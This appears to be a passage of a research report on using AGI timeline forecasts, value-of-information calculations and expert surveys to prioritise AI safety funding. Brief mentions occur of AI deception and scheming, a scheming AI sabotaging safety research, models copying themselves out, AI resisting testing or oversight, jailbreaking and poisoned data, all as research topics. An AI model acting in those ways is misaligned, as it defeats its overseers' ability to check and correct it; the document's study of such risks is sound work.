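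The direction of a result also tends to be more reliable than its size. In both spending models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer, even though their assumptions are very different. But a foundation with $1 billion would spend $50 million a year under one model and up to $350 million under the other. The foundation could reasonably spend faster based on such models, but to decide how much faster, it would need other evidence, such as whether it can find enough good projects and people to fund.

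## When a better forecast would change the choice

The foundation could also pay for a better forecast of AGI's arrival before deciding how fast to spend. Forecasting uses money and skilled people that could go into research, so the foundation needs to know the value of information. This is how much it could expect to gain by choosing after seeing the forecast instead of before. If the foundation would make the same choice whatever the forecast, that gain is zero, however accurate the forecaster is.

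### What a forecast is worth

In an invented example, a funder can afford only one of two research agendas. Agenda A, quick tests and safeguards for current models, is worth 6 if decisive AI comes early and 3 if it comes late. Agenda B, a long theory programme, is worth 1 if decisive AI comes early and 8 if it comes late. The units are arbitrary, and the figures already include leverage. The funder puts the probability of early arrival at 0.4.

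expected value of A = 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2

expected value of B = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2

The funder should choose B. A higher probability of early arrival helps A and hurts B, and the two tie when it reaches 0.5.

Perfect information would tell the funder for certain when AI will arrive:

value of perfect information = expected value of picking the best option in each scenario − expected value of the best option now

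With perfect information about when AI will arrive, the funder would pick A in the early scenario and B in the late one, for an expected value of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. Without that information the expected value is 5.2, so no forecast of AI's arrival can improve this choice by more than 7.2 − 5.2 = 2.0 in expected value.

Real forecasters make mistakes. To value an imperfect forecast, the funder has to consider each report the forecaster might give and what it would do in response:

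value of imperfect information = sum over possible reports of (probability of the report × expected value of the best option given that report) − expected value of the best option now

Suppose the forecaster will say either "early" or "late", and is right 80% of the time whether arrival is actually early or late. She will say "early" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If she does, the funder should raise its probability of early arrival from 0.4 to 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73.

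| Report | Probability of the report | Probability of early arrival afterwards | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early" | 0.44 | 0.73 | 5.18 | 2.91 |
| "Late" | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3.43 | 7.00 |

The funder would follow the forecaster's report, for an expected value of 0.44 × 5.18 + 0.56 × 7.00 = 6.2. The forecast is worth 1.0, half as much as perfect information. Its value falls steadily as the forecaster becomes less accurate, and reaches zero at 60% accuracy. That is still better than chance, but a report of "early" would only raise the probability to 0.5, which is too low for the funder to gain by changing the choice.

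If new evidence moves the funder's estimate from 0.40 to 0.45, B still wins by 4.85 to 4.35, so the update has no value for this choice. An update from 0.40 to 0.60 would make A better by 1.0. An update from 0.49 to 0.51 would also change the choice, but the funder would gain only 0.1 by switching. Forecasts can change a choice most easily when the options are close, but that is also when a wrong choice loses the least value.

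Levin's student faced one of these close choices, because she expected a master's degree to gain her only 0.08 of a year. If she moved five percentage points of probability from the latest arrival date to the earliest, she would expect the degree to lose her 0.08 of a year instead. That small update would reverse her decision, but only about a month of work depends on it.

A funder that can split its budget has no single threshold. If each doubling of spending on a scenario brings the same gain, and leverage is equal across scenarios, the funder should move 5% of its budget to the early scenario when its probability for that scenario rises from 0.40 to 0.45. This move would bring less than 1% of the gain from doubling the whole budget. Responding to a rise from one third to two thirds would bring about a third of the gain from doubling.

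### Do timeline updates change sound plans?

In April 2025, people on the EA Forum debated whether they were paying too much attention to AI timelines. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) claimed that most updates to timelines make no difference to anyone with a strong plan. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced models indefinitely. In her view, people had known for at least two years that a catastrophe was too likely and too close. If every change in the forecasts affects a plan, she wrote, the plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She made an exception for people estimating timelines carefully to guide their own work or to reach the public, as *AI 2027* did.

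Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. They treated the median arrival date as a deadline and overlooked what a project achieves along the way and the chance that AI comes later. In the A and B example, a funder who raises the probability of early arrival from 0.45 to 0.55 and then plans as though it were certain will think A is ahead by 5, when it is ahead by only 0.5. Switching to A could easily lose more than the 0.5 it gains.

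Levin shared her complaint about median dates, but he disagreed that people already know what they need to know. He listed five choices that would benefit from narrower estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will take place:

- which political strategy to follow, since the current US administration may or may not be the one deciding;
- whether to put effort into public communication or into research and training, since later decision-makers may not remember what people said in 2025;
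- whether to leave work for graduate school;
- when philanthropists should spend their money;
- how much technical safety research to do now, since later models may differ from today's.

Another commenter gave a more specific version of the political choice, in which someone is deciding which US party to specialise in influencing. She has more reason to choose the Republicans if transformative AI will arrive by January 2029, after which the commenter gave the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding the presidency. If she would be twice as effective with Democrats, she should still choose the Republicans when the chance that the key decisions come before 2029 is above one third. Greenblatt puts only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, while the AI Futures Project's November forecasts could support a figure well above one third. A forecast that settled this disagreement could be very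 valuable to her.

Large changes in AGI timelines also affect how fast philanthropists should spend. In Cook and Corlouer's model, moving the median AGI date from 2040 to 2030 can more than double the best spending rate, but a shift of a few months would barely change it. Levin's list therefore shows that timelines matter to good planning, but in most of his examples the forecast would have to move by several years to change the choice.

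Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, took a similar position. He thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans, but he advised against adjusting them monthly. He also wanted many people to keep building skills and organisations for the 2030s, since this might give them about ten times as much leverage. Even if this preparation were useless in the early scenario, it would be better than direct work as long as the chance of that scenario stayed below 90%. David Manheim argued that a government facing 90% unemployment or a risk of extinction needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

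Elmore offered a pause as an example of a plan that works on any timeline, and Michael Dickens agreed that slowing AI down works in the largest number of scenarios. A commenter called calebp doubted this, because a campaign for a pause has to decide how quickly to spend its money and how to prepare for "warning shots" (accidents that alert the public before it is too late), and both decisions depend on timing. Another commenter cited Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest.

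Elmore thought trying to time the campaign was too clever. People will see a pause as the remedy for an accident only if they have heard of it beforehand, and she expected PauseAI to gain influence by talking about it. Someone else cited research finding that US presidents tend to gain influence over Congress, rather than use it up, when they win votes there. The disagreement is about whether campaigners have a fixed stock of influence. They need a forecast to decide when to campaign if they can use their influence only once, but they should start now on any timeline if using it builds more.

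Forecasts can also be useful for persuading other people. The formulas above leave this out because they cover only the reader's own choice. Levin thought timeline models had drawn in people, including some in government, who would otherwise have worked on something else. Elmore thought such models cause panic and lead people to quibble over the dates.

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) estimated that engineers would need at most 18 months to build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether they have ten years or a hundred. Training new people takes longer, so he set a second threshold at about five years. If AGI is closer than that, the field might prefer experienced people who can contribute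 immediately; otherwise, it should recruit and mentor people who may need years of study.

In 2022 this rule gave almost everyone the same answer because, as johnswentworth noted, most forecasters were very confident that AGI would not come within 18 months. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's methods gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. A superhuman AI researcher is not exactly the same milestone as AGI, but anyone who takes those dates seriously is now close to his first threshold and well within his second.

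One commenter objected that some research is worth starting only if there is plenty of time. A theory of what makes something an agent could take many years to become useful, whereas better methods of confining an AI might soon provide a few extra weeks. johnswentworth replied that good foundational work solves problems that block many approaches, so it produces useful results along the way. In the invented example, his reply would mean that B is worth more than 1 in the early scenario. If it were worth 4, the funder should prefer B as long as the probability of early arrival was below 0.71.

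Jacob Cannell thought that theory stops being useful much sooner. Scientists had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. He argued that if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it already exists, and nobody should begin a research career that will produce nothing for five years.

Daniel Paleka raised a different objection, that the first dangerous models were more likely to resemble current ones if they arrived within ten years than if they took ten to thirty. Methods for interpreting transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, might fail completely on another design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal but wanted forecasters to ask about it directly instead of estimating dates. Adam Jermyn answered that dates are also evidence about design. If the world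 lost the ability to make computer chips, for example, AGI would take longer and researchers would have time to invent a different design. Thane Ruthenis pointed out a danger in asking directly: a convincing public argument about which design will succeed could help companies build it.

A smaller change in forecast timelines may be enough to change the choices of people working on policy. *AGI Timelines in Governance* responds to Miles Brundage's claim that the right actions are mostly the same on any timeline, and argues that a difference of more than a couple of years can change them. The post estimates how likely each of several strategies is to be more promising on one timeline than on another. It gives 80% for work on an AI safety community in China, 65% for coordinating with national governments and 60% for avoiding publicity about AGI risk. A campaigner has little reason to abandon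 a working project when the ranking has a 60% chance of being right.

The probability of AGI at which someone should decide to work on AI safety at all may be far from 50%. *Clarifying the kind of timelines work I think is low-importance* argues that research was valuable when it helped people see that AGI by 2050 had at least a 10% chance, but that it matters much less whether the figure is one third or two thirds. That is reasonable if a 10% chance is already enough to make AI safety a priority. But it is poor advice for a funder splitting a budget between work for AGI before 2050 and work for AGI after 2050, because the funder should double the first share if the probability doubles.

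### Choosing which questions to forecast

The suggestion that forecasters ask about a system's design instead of its date implies that some questions are worth more than others. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how much more. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them working on AI risk, and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records. The interviews began with an "ultimate question": what is the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? (They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.)

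The interviewers then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and that would greatly change the answer. Each person's events formed a "conditional tree", in which every branch leads to a new probability of extinction. Staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions for a yes or no answer. The Institute offered $1,000 to people whose interviews produced the most valuable questions.

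To score a question, a forecaster estimates the chance of a yes and how worried she would be after each answer. The score is the expected fall in her uncertainty about extinction:

value of a question = H(p) − q × H(p if yes) − (1 − q) × H(p if no)

Here *p* is her probability of extinction, *q* is the probability of a yes answer, and *H* is entropy, which is zero when she is certain and highest at 50%. The researchers divided each score by *H(p)*, the most she could learn.

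Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 10%. One event has a 20% chance of happening, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would resolve about 14% of her uncertainty about extinction. A more dramatic event, which would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening, would resolve less than 6%. The interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, even though less dramatic ones can be more informative.

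Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings by staff and collaborators standing in for the experts, to choose 13 questions for a closer look. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of those. Eleven experts answered shorter surveys. For comparison, the superforecasters also judged ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

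| Question | Resolved by | Uncertainty resolved, superforecasters | Uncertainty resolved, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost above $5 million | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
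| No AGI passes a set of tests for alignment | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence (platform question) | 2027 | 0.3% | Not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. McCaslin and colleagues were not surprised, since people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right. Questions about alignment and harm from AI also made up a larger share of the interview questions than of the platform questions.

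The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and with so few forecasters, one extreme answer can put a question at the top. The researchers deliberately included a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which had placed in the bottom half of their first screening. It came second among the experts' questions for 2030, so the screening probably removed other good questions. The process also took a lot of work.

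The most informative question depends on who is asking. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which summarises a related project, found that people worried about AI would learn most from questions about alignment research. Sceptics would learn more from questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm, because theoretical arguments had not persuaded them. A foundation with both groups on its board can't assume that one set of questions will help everyone.

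Timing also limits which questions a funder can use. The experts expected questions for 2050–2070 to resolve about nine times as much uncertainty as questions for 2030, but a funder choosing grants this year needs questions that resolve before it commits the money.

Even a timely answer might not affect the choice of research. The Institute's scores measure changes in belief about extinction. If AI systems stopped millions of people from voting, a funder might become much more worried about extinction but have no more reason to prefer agenda A to agenda B. To rank questions for that funder, forecasters would have to ask how each answer changes the probability of early arrival or the value of either agenda, and whether it changes the choice. In the budget-splitting case described above, the two approaches agree if the ultimate question is whether arrival is early or late, because the funder's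 expected gain from an answer equals the expected fall in entropy.

Language models may eventually make good questions easier to find. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model read recent news and proposed a smaller question that would resolve within 30 days. The study then compared the original question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after the smaller question's answer became known. Models with greater general ability tended to propose more informative questions (a correlation of 0.90), but the best three only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the other five did not reliably beat it.

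The *CruxBench* test relies on busy markets and answers that come within a month, so it can't show whether models would find good questions about research that takes ten years. Dai and colleagues also warn that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Some don't account for how likely an event is, so they would give a high rank to a question about a dramatic event with a 1% chance.

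### Robust choices and triggers

A funder can also look for an option that depends less on the forecast. Suppose it finds agenda C, worth 4 if AI comes early and 5.5 if it comes late. Under C, researchers might develop testing methods that they could keep adapting to new systems. C is never the best agenda once the arrival date is known, but it does fairly well in both scenarios, which makes it a robust choice.

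A funder can compare robust choices by regret, the difference between what an option achieves in a scenario and what the best option would have achieved there. A cautious funder might choose the agenda with the smallest maximum regret across the scenarios.

| Agenda | Value if early | Value if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
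| B | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

C has half the maximum regret of the others, and the funder can work this out without any probabilities. If the probability of early arrival is 0.4, C has an expected value of 4.9, which is 0.3 less than B's, but C gives a much better result if AI comes early. C also has the highest expected value when the probability is between about 0.45 and 0.56. In that range, the funder should choose C whether it trusts its forecast or ignores it.

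A middle option can make a weak forecast more useful. With only A and B available, a forecast from someone who was right 60% of the time was worth nothing. With C available, her forecast would be worth about 0.12, because a report of "early" would justify moving from B to C. But the update from 0.40 to 0.45 still doesn't change the choice, because B remains very slightly ahead.

Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for such options, just as they advise planning for several scenarios instead of one predicted date. They distinguish investments that make sense in any scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, from policies that depend on a timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, assume that AI will come soon. Google DeepMind has a similar concern about uncertain timing, so in its safety plan it prefers safeguards that it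 could put in place quickly.

Reviewers of the RAND report's machine-written drafts had to correct invented citations, outdated information and claims that overstated their sources' confidence. The report draws together published work and contains no new experiments, so its advice depends on that literature and the researchers' judgement. RAND also does some of the evaluation work that the report recommends funding.

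Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting is useful even for a robust plan that works on any timeline, because it shows planners what to watch and when to reconsider the parts that do depend on timing. Their triggers serve this purpose. For example, if an AI system completes several-week software projects without human help, that is a reason to revise plans that assume long timelines. They also match triggers to the type of policy. They say governments should respond to dangerous capabilities when someone demonstrates them, but can wait for visible changes in employment or wages before adjusting support for workers, provided they have built the necessary programmes in advance.

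A useful trigger has to be strong enough to change the choice. In the example with only A and B, the funder needs an observation at least 1.5 times as likely if AI is coming early as if it is coming late, since anything weaker would leave the probability of early arrival below 0.5. Waiting for a signal can also make the research less valuable. If a signal with 80% accuracy will arrive next year, waiting for it raises the expected value from 5.2 to 6.2 before counting that loss, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the value of whichever agenda the funder then picks by less than about 16%. The loss could be greater for research that takes years to build up.

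Sarma and colleagues warn against letting triggers set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to define the right threshold in advance and then argue about what crossing it means. Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether the company's models had plausibly reached its early warning threshold. A trigger that only requires a fresh assessment doesn't commit anyone to a foolish response, but it also makes it easier for an organisation to do the assessment and then take no action.

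Funders need to know how much each agenda would achieve if it received the money, which timelines don't cover. The report's third main recommendation, conditional forecasts, addresses this gap. If B were worth 6 instead of 8 in the late scenario, A would score higher, 4.2 to 4.0, with no change in timelines. Checking the estimate of 8 could therefore be more informative than spending months refining the 0.4 probability.

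The main objection to robust choice is that it still depends on which scenarios the funder includes. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI will keep improving, and acknowledge that they don't develop a scenario with a long stall in progress. Suppose the funder adds such a scenario to the example, and in it A is worth 1, B 10 and C 4. C's maximum regret rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so the rule now selects B. This holds even if the funder thinks a stall has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because maximum regret doesn't depend on how probable each scenario is.

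Adding an agenda that the funder would not choose by either method can also change the recommendation. If the funder returns to the two original scenarios and adds a fourth agenda, worth 10 if AI comes early and nothing if it comes late, A replaces C as the agenda with the smallest maximum regret.

People can therefore call very different plans robust. Elmore calls a pause robust because she thinks it would help whether AI progress is fast or slow. Sarma and colleagues want investments that also preserve American leadership in AI, which a pause might put at risk. They disagree about what counts as a good outcome as well as what might happen, and calculating regret can't settle their disagreement.

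Probabilities can at least show whether an omitted scenario matters. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the funder leaves out the stall, C beats B by 4.75 to 4.5. If the funder includes the stall, B is better when the chance of a stall is above 4%. The funder only needs a forecast good enough to tell whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

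## Expert judgements of which research areas will pay off

The funder in the invented example knew that its theory programme would be worth 8 if AI comes late. Real funders usually have to get such figures from researchers. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and published what they described as the first explicit ranking of its kind. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, released it in May 2025 to guide funders.

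### What the researchers were asked

The team took most of its list from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of language models, revised it after talking to about 15 experts, and sorted the areas into 20 categories, leaving out policy research. It then invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers in the areas listed, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each participant chose one or more categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas inside them. They made 546 assessments in total, or about five per area.

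For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements".

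promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, which left 76. These came top:

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities models gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
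| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues counted six of the top ten areas as work on improving tests of dangerous capabilities. Theory ranked much lower, and most of the lowest-ranked areas were about the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

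### How firm the ranking is

The top-ranked area's score is based on three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings. If one of the three people who rated its importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the score would have fallen to about 19.8 and the area would have come third. If that person had been neutral, it would have come sixth. Weapons testing, which came second, would have fallen to 14th if one importance rating and one tractability rating had each been a point lower.

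Changing one rating moves an area less when more people have rated it. Sixteen people rated the search for abilities that a model has but doesn't show in ordinary tests. This area ranked sixth, and one lower importance rating would lower it by only one place. But if those 16 were a random sample of the relevant experts, the spread of their answers would still give its score a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way. That range, 17.0 to 20.2, includes the scores of nearly all of the top 15 areas.

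The top 15 also includes two areas by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues write that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but these two averaged 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Under the stated rule, the areas in 16th and 19th place would replace them. The team advises readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right given the sample.

Respondents chose their own categories, so evaluation specialists scored evaluation and hardware specialists scored hardware. If one group marks more generously than another, its areas score higher regardless of merit, and adding respondents alone wouldn't fix this. Respondents might also favour research that brings them grants, which O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. But self-interest can't fully explain the scores, since the people who chose deep learning theory gave its four areas an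 average importance of only 2.00 to 2.67.

Comparisons within a category avoid much of this problem, since mostly the same people rated every area in it. For example, ten people rated the importance of both debate (AI models argue against each other in front of a human judge) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (one model's judgements help train another). Debate scored 14.35 and AI feedback 8.68. A funder can trust that gap more than the roughly three-point gap between first and tenth place overall.

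Self-selection also left some areas with too few ratings to be ranked, including every area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also went unranked, although the shortest timelines are now based on expecting that kind of automation.

A score of 20 also doesn't mean that an area would do twice as much good as one with a score of 10. Respondents can answer "strongly agree" whether they think an area could prevent human extinction or an accident that kills 200 people. Unlike the leverage models, the survey doesn't estimate how much good the work would do.

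The experts' general preference for testing and monitoring is better supported than the rank of any single research area. Nine people rated agent monitoring and 14 or 15 rated evaluation methods, and their answers were unusually similar in both cases.

### The effect of a two-year, $10 million test

The tractability question includes a time horizon, so a programme that needs ten years should get a low rating even from someone who is sure that AI will arrive late and that the programme will work. The long theory programme in the invented example would therefore do badly on tractability in both scenarios. The word "measurable" probably also favours evaluation research, because evaluation produces measurements.

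The effect of the time limit can be estimated by giving a low-ranked area the same tractability score as the top-ranked area, 4.25, and leaving its importance score unchanged. Embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, would rise from 59th place to 28th. The time limit therefore lowers theory's ranking, but these respondents also rated theory as less important, on a question that has no time limit. Access control, which restricts who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), would rise from 44th to joint third.

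O'Brien and colleagues list access control among the areas that respondents rated important but much less tractable. Their summary counts eight such areas, but their table has nine:

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
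| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing (protecting data while chips process it) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (using weaker AI to help train stronger AI) | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

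Most of these are security engineering. A rating of 3 is neutral, so respondents were unsure whether spending $10 million over two years would pay off, rather than convinced that it would fail. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. They may well be right, but they didn't ask respondents what $100 million would achieve, so the survey can't show that the money would be well spent.

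### Lists made by discussion

Experts can also set priorities by agreeing on a text. For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a committee that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore in April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds to emphasize points of broad agreement.

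The Singapore Consensus sorts research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control of systems after deployment, but doesn't rank topics. People can agree more easily when nobody's field comes last, but the list gives little help to a funder who can afford only three topics out of thirty. It does include a criterion that the survey lacks, "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rival companies or countries lose little by sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A government could use that criterion directly to choose joint projects.

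A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors made societal resilience a fourth group because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also named three critical problems: misuse, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and AI that resists testing or oversight. Events seem to have prompted these changes more than forecasts did. The contributors called the science on AI-generated sexual abuse images comparatively mature and saw the main obstacles as slow adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. Funding another detection method might therefore add little.

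For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts, had 14 workshop participants score the most promising areas, and asked seven more experts how hard each would be to carry out. They published two top-ten lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness, which also takes account of effort and how much others are already doing. Only two areas, a risk management framework for AI agents and sharing information about incidents, appear on both. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance and an online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the other list.

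Funders will therefore get very different advice if they ask experts what matters most than if they ask where extra effort goes furthest. For example, confidential computing came fourth for importance in the 2026 workshop but wasn't in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The 2025 respondents also rated it important but harder to advance.

Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. Standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Outside experts gave the scores, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

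Delphi surveys, which some governments use for research planning, could be a compromise between private ratings and open discussion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study in which 272 experts ranked risks rather than research areas, judging how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who should be responsible for it. They disagreed more about risks such as misalignment and the centralisation of power, which have no track record to estimate from. The study did not cover whether anything would reduce the risks, which matters to funders because even a severe risk is a poor target for a grant if no affordable project can reduce it. The paper suggests a separate Delphi study on that question.

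### Which research AI will speed up first

An area can also be a bad investment because AI will soon do the work more cheaply. The author of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a post on the EA Forum, tried to forecast the order in which AI will make different areas of research progress ten times faster. The post covers five areas of safety research and five areas of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. It rates each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to automation:

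- how short the tasks are (weight 1.0);
- how much of the work is routine engineering instead of insight (1.5);
- how much data AI could learn from (0.2);
- how clearly researchers can tell success from failure (2.5);
- how far progress depends on labour instead of computing power (2.5);
- how little harm a scheming AI could do by sabotaging the work (0.4);
- how much AI companies want to automate it (0.5).

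score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ sum of weights

The ratings combine the author's judgement, formed after skimming papers in each area, with the average of ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The author's judgement counted somewhat more.

| Area | Type | Clear feedback | Depends on labour | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
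| Training and running efficiency | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Dangerous capability tests | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
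| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people struggle to check) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the author expects most capabilities areas to speed up first. The biggest reason is how quickly researchers get feedback. An engineer can see immediately whether a training run got cheaper, while a theorist may not know for years whether an idea was right.

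The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to the weights. Safety's one large advantage is that it needs less computing power. The two averages would be equal if computing power had a weight of about 5.4 instead of 2.5, with the ratings unchanged. Someone who thinks computing power is by far the biggest constraint on capabilities research could therefore accept every rating and reach the opposite conclusion.

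A commenter disagreed with the ratings for task length, arguing that capabilities researchers have to test whether a new model is better, and that once models can do week-long tasks, each straightforward test takes a week. Much alignment research, the commenter argued, could still proceed on tasks lasting minutes or hours. The commenter also objected to treating scheming as a middling handicap, since AI systems will either scheme or not. The author agreed that it would be better to model those two cases separately, but found that removing the scheming factor didn't change the conclusion.

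METR's November assessment of Anthropic can't settle the matter, because benchmark scores don't show how much the company's safety research sped up.

The post advises human researchers to spend more time on concepts, new ideas and working out how AI could cause harm, and to leave engineering-heavy work that can wait to AI. It also recommends writing detailed project proposals that AI systems could carry out, publishing failed experiments for them to learn from, and building better tests of whether a safety method works. It most favours building tools to automate safety research now, though such tools could also speed up capabilities.

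This can be reconciled with the 2025 survey, whose respondents preferred testing and monitoring to theory, by considering when people need the results. They need dangerous capability tests for this year's models this year, even if AI could run them more cheaply in 2028. It is harder to justify building a large stock of test software now for the models of 2028. But an area that AI will be slow to take over isn't automatically a good one for people to work on. Alignment theory is expected to be automated last mainly because progress in it is hard to judge, which is also a problem for human theorists and their funders.

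### Can anyone predict research results?

All these lists are based on the assumption that experts can tell in advance which research will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a narrow version of that skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting past its safeguards), and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

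Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs on language models, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even a panel of the best performer on each topic, picked after the results were in, reached only 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and that could look up older papers, got 29 pairs right (64.4%), compared with 22 for the experts' majority vote. With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

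The trained system was right on 77% of the 1,585 pairs in the full test. On unpublished projects it was right 63.6% of the time, which may be closer to what a funder could expect. Standard models of the time did no better than chance, partly because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the two ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained for this kind of comparison can match or beat much larger ones, again on language research.

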